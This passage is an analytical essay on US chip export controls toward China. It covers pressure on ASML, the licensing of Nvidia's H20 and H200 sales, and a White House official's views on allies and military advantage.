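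The quarrel is useful to Beijing. The Dutch foreign minister voiced his objections during a visit there, and the Chinese state media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported them alongside criticism from the EU's trade commissioner. In 2023 Kanapathy described a French display of independence in China as a victory for Beijing's "divide-and-conquer strategy." He blamed Paris for that, but controls that Washington forces on its allies can also divide them from the United States.

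IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, citing the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020.

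The strength of his argument depends on how long they would take to catch up. McGuire estimated that a factory using only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. If these estimates are about right, a stricter ban could hold China back for years, even if it made Chinese engineers work harder. But if China could catch up much sooner, the ban would delay it only briefly, and ASML would still lose a large market.

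The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators had already softened the part on servicing. The earlier text would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the current text would allow it with American permission. The effect on Chinese factories would depend on how readily US officials gave that permission.

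## AI chips, export licences and China's military

Chinese companies have less need for advanced factories at home if BIS lets them buy Nvidia's AI chips. Kanapathy has said very little about such sales. In his 2023 testimony, he mentioned artificial intelligence once, noting that the October 2022 rules covered AI chips and certain organisations developing advanced computing for military use. He concluded that Washington should use economic tools to protect vital interests, including "the preservation of U.S. military advantages."

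This is a security argument for keeping China's armed forces behind America's, whatever happens to the market for chips. Kanapathy did not estimate how much the controls slow Chinese AI or how much computing power the Chinese military needs. He also urged American companies to invest at home and in allied countries instead of strengthening "a potential adversary." The same reasoning could apply to selling chips, but he was writing about investment.

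At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), Kanapathy did not mention AI chips or export licences in his spoken statement, and no commissioner asked about them. In the most closely related exchange, Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether Europe could help deter an attack on Taiwan by threatening sanctions. Kanapathy doubted it, because a war would wreck the world economy anyway, and Chinese leaders who had accepted that might not care about sanctions. He preferred "hard deterrence," meaning military strength.

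His doubts about sanctions don't necessarily extend to chip controls. Threatening sanctions works only if Beijing fears the loss, while chip controls are meant to limit what China's military can build.

### His complaint about licences

Both American and foreign companies could need a licence under the AI chip rules. Kanapathy wrote that BIS's licensing decisions favoured certain American companies and restricted their foreign competitors, which "severely undermines U.S. credibility among allies and partners." In his view, the US government was enforcing the favoured companies' monopoly on selling sensitive technology to China.

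Suppose an American company and a Taiwanese one both want to sell phone chips to Huawei, and BIS licenses only the American one. Huawei still gets its chips, and the American company picks up its rival's orders. BIS should have refused both companies if the chips are dangerous in Huawei's hands, and it had no security reason to refuse the Taiwanese one if they are harmless.

Kanapathy named no companies, but his testimony links at this point to a March 2023 Reuters story about Nvidia's plans for sales to Huawei, which tighter restrictions would have put at risk. He probably had Huawei's American suppliers in mind, though the link doesn't show which licences he meant.

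The best-known licences to sell to Huawei belonged to Intel, for laptop processors, and Qualcomm, for 4G phone chips. Both companies received them in 2020. If Kanapathy meant these licences, he was criticising a practice that began under the administration he had served. BIS revoked some of the Huawei licences, including Intel's and Qualcomm's, in May 2024, eleven months after he testified.

He didn't say whether BIS should have refused the American companies too or licensed their rivals. His concern about military advantages suggests he would favour refusing everyone. The complaint is also somewhat at odds with his warning that foreign companies would take the business American ones had to give up, since in this case the American companies gained.

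### Whether the controls protect a military lead

The controls can protect a military lead only if they leave China short of computing power and the shortage affects military projects. The evidence for the shortage is stronger than the evidence that it affects military projects.

Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) reported in January that even optimistic roadmaps showed no Chinese chip matching Nvidia's H200 before late 2027, and none at scale. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, so this would put Chinese chipmakers at least three and a half years behind on that chip, and Nvidia has since released a newer generation, Blackwell. The estimate is based on product plans, which can change. Invezz attributed the gap to China's limited access to advanced chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step in which manufacturers join a processor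 to its memory. US controls directly restrict the equipment and the memory.

US officials took a different view of Huawei when they decided to allow H200 sales in December 2025. They concluded that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, a person familiar with the deliberations said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025).

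Both claims could be true, because Huawei could sell an excellent system while China as a whole remained short of computing power. If one H200 does the work of three Huawei chips, Huawei can match a system of 100 H200s by linking 300 of its own chips, though its system would use more electricity and space. But if Chinese factories can make only 300,000 of those chips a year, they add no more computing power than 100,000 H200s would.

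Chinese companies' orders suggest that the shortage was real. According to Invezz, they had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, or at least $54 billion worth. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a Washington think tank's estimate that Nvidia had sold about the same number in the United States. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so actual demand may have been lower. Still, the Chinese companies would have had little reason to order this many if Huawei could supply everything they wanted.

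It is much less clear that the shortage holds back China's military. A weapons laboratory that needs one large system could buy it from Huawei, or get Nvidia chips the way blacklisted universities have. The armed forces can also get priority when chips are scarce, which would leave commercial companies with most of the shortage. The controls should matter more for projects that need very large amounts of computing power, such as training the most capable models or running them for many users at once. So Kanapathy's argument is strongest if military advantage comes to depend on AI at that scale.

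Jensen Huang agrees with the critics who say chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang has largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is therefore good for US security. The sales that Washington has allowed since August 2025 partly test his argument.

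### The H20 and H200 decisions

In August 2025 the administration lifted its ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, in return for a share of the proceeds. Liza Tobin, who like Kanapathy had worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, objected. She said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that the United States had handed China "the key to unlock their biggest constraint in the AI race."

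Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns, which gave Huawei some relief from American competition. Some White House officials saw the result as a win for Nvidia's Chinese rivals and began looking for another approach, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*.

They considered options from selling China no AI chips at all to letting Nvidia flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. On 8 December 2025 Trump chose a middle course. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and said that Xi Jinping had responded positively. The H200 was the first chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation that Washington had agreed to let China buy without the company weakening it. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the administration still had strict controls and that Blackwell chips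 would stay in America (California Insider, *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*).

BIS put the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026. BIS and the State, Defense and Energy departments would review each application individually. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for China would first pass through the United States, where officials would inspect them and collect a 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose to tax the chips as imports.

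The objections to the H200 sales went beyond military use. Michael Horowitz, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, thought the decision undermined American competition with China and reflected a generally more dovish policy. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes a concern that Nvidia might make fewer chips for American customers if it used limited manufacturing capacity to make H200s for China. The United States would then lose computing power as China gained it.

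There was also resistance inside the government. The *Financial Times* reported that the State Department wanted tougher conditions to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security interests, and that Chinese customers held off ordering while they waited to learn the terms (relayed in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*).

Washington eventually approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Three people told the technology news site The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce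 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and only case by case. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

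Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October. She said it had no current plans to ship more and had included none in its sales forecast. She didn't explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, so the stock in Hong Kong probably doesn't come from that quarter's sales alone.

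These events count against Huang's argument. American sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy, and Beijing restricted both the H20 and the H200 even though those companies needed more computing power. Years of American controls may partly explain why Beijing did not want to rely on Nvidia, as Huang's supporters could argue, but its drive for self-reliance began before the controls, which may only have sped it up.

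The same events make the sales look less dangerous so far than Tobin feared, but mostly because of Beijing's actions. If Beijing released the 600,000 chips, China would gain a large amount of computing power that Washington has already agreed to sell. Chinese companies can also use the chips that stay outside the mainland.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that restricts remote access and tightens controls on chips that designers have made at outside factories. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip if BIS hasn't approved its designer, and the rule leaves the factory fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to get around the weakness of Chinese factories by having their chips made abroad. Congress is also moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China in the annual defence bill.

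Kanapathy's complaint about licences could also apply to the H200 sales. Washington has licensed Nvidia to sell China advanced chips and arranged to collect a tariff on them, while asking the Dutch to give up sales of ASML's machines. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask whether the controls are about security or about who gets the money. This could do similar damage to American credibility, although it isn't quite the monopoly Kanapathy described, because Nvidia has no Dutch competitor in AI chips.

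### Kanapathy's part in these decisions

When Kanapathy returned to government, Beacon Global Strategies (2025) said he would be the White House lead on East Asian security and would coordinate policy between departments. Someone in that job might well have had a say in whether to sell AI chips to China. But there is no known report of his role in the H20 or H200 decisions, and his public silence on them is not evidence that he supported or opposed them.

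The most detailed account of the administration's divisions, by Caputo and Curi, concerns chips that companies were suspected of diverting to China, not the licensed H200 sales. Caputo and Curi spoke to six people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. On 5 November 2026 Lutnick met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Kanapathy's superior, Marco Rubio. The others wanted new restrictions. Lutnick warned Trump that these would "start a trade war with China," and the others answered that Beijing was already doing what he feared.

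Trump sided with them, as he had in May and August, but the Commerce Department still hadn't acted when the article appeared six days later. A department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The article doesn't mention Kanapathy.

Kanapathy had described a similar dispute in his testimony. He wrote that the French military had long seen China as a threat but couldn't convince the economic ministries or political leaders, and that the same had been true in Washington less than a decade earlier. In November 2026 the Commerce Department was again resisting the security officials, but this time the Treasury sided with them.

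Kanapathy's only other known remark on economic dealings with Beijing is from October 2023, when he told Reuters that the Biden administration's resumption of economic dialogues was "a win for China." He was talking about meetings between officials, so the remark doesn't show what he thinks of the chip sales that Trump later approved.
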